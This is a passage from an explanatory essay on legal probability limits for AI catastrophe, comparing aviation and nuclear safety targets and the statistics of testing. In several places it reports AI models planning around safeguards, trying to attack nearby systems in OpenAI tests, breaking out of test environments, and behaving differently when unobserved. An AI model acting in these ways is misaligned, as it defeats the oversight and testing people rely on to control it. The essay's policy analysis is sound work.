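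None of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, although regulators do this for some other technologies. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for each reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage.

The strongest argument for limits of this kind is that AI companies are already choosing how much risk to accept. When Anthropic calls a risk low and releases a model, or OpenAI decides that it has minimised a risk sufficiently, a few executives choose for everyone else. A legal limit would let elected governments make that choice in public. It would also bind every developer in the country equally, which would partly answer Anthropic's complaint that a careful company would lose too much by stopping alone.

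People can also discover that a number is wrong. The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At least five reactors have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. That is worse than the American goal, although the goal did not apply to the Soviet or Japanese plants. Nobody could have made this comparison if regulators had asked only for a "low" risk.

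The case against begins with where the numbers come from. Aviation regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems, and assumed that an airliner had about a hundred systems whose failure could destroy it:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers can test a machine's parts to see how often they fail. AI has no record of catastrophes to start from, and a model that plans around its safeguards doesn't fail at a steady rate the way a pump does. Huw Price suggested airline safety as a benchmark for AI, which provides a target but no way to tell whether a developer has met it.

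A risk limit that nobody can check might make things worse. Totals like Carlsmith's are so sensitive to small changes that a company required to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 could do so by choosing slightly optimistic values for each step. NASA's very low risk target for the space shuttle did not make the shuttle safe, and it may have reassured managers who should have listened to the engineers.

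The objections are much stronger against a legal limit on extinction risk than against limits on what developers can measure. A regulator could cap how often a model breaks out of a test environment, or how often attackers get past its safeguards. In one set of OpenAI's tests, designed to tempt a model into attacking nearby systems, the earlier model tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. As a rule of thumb, 300 independent tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below 1%. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million such tests. Both calculations assume that the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it.
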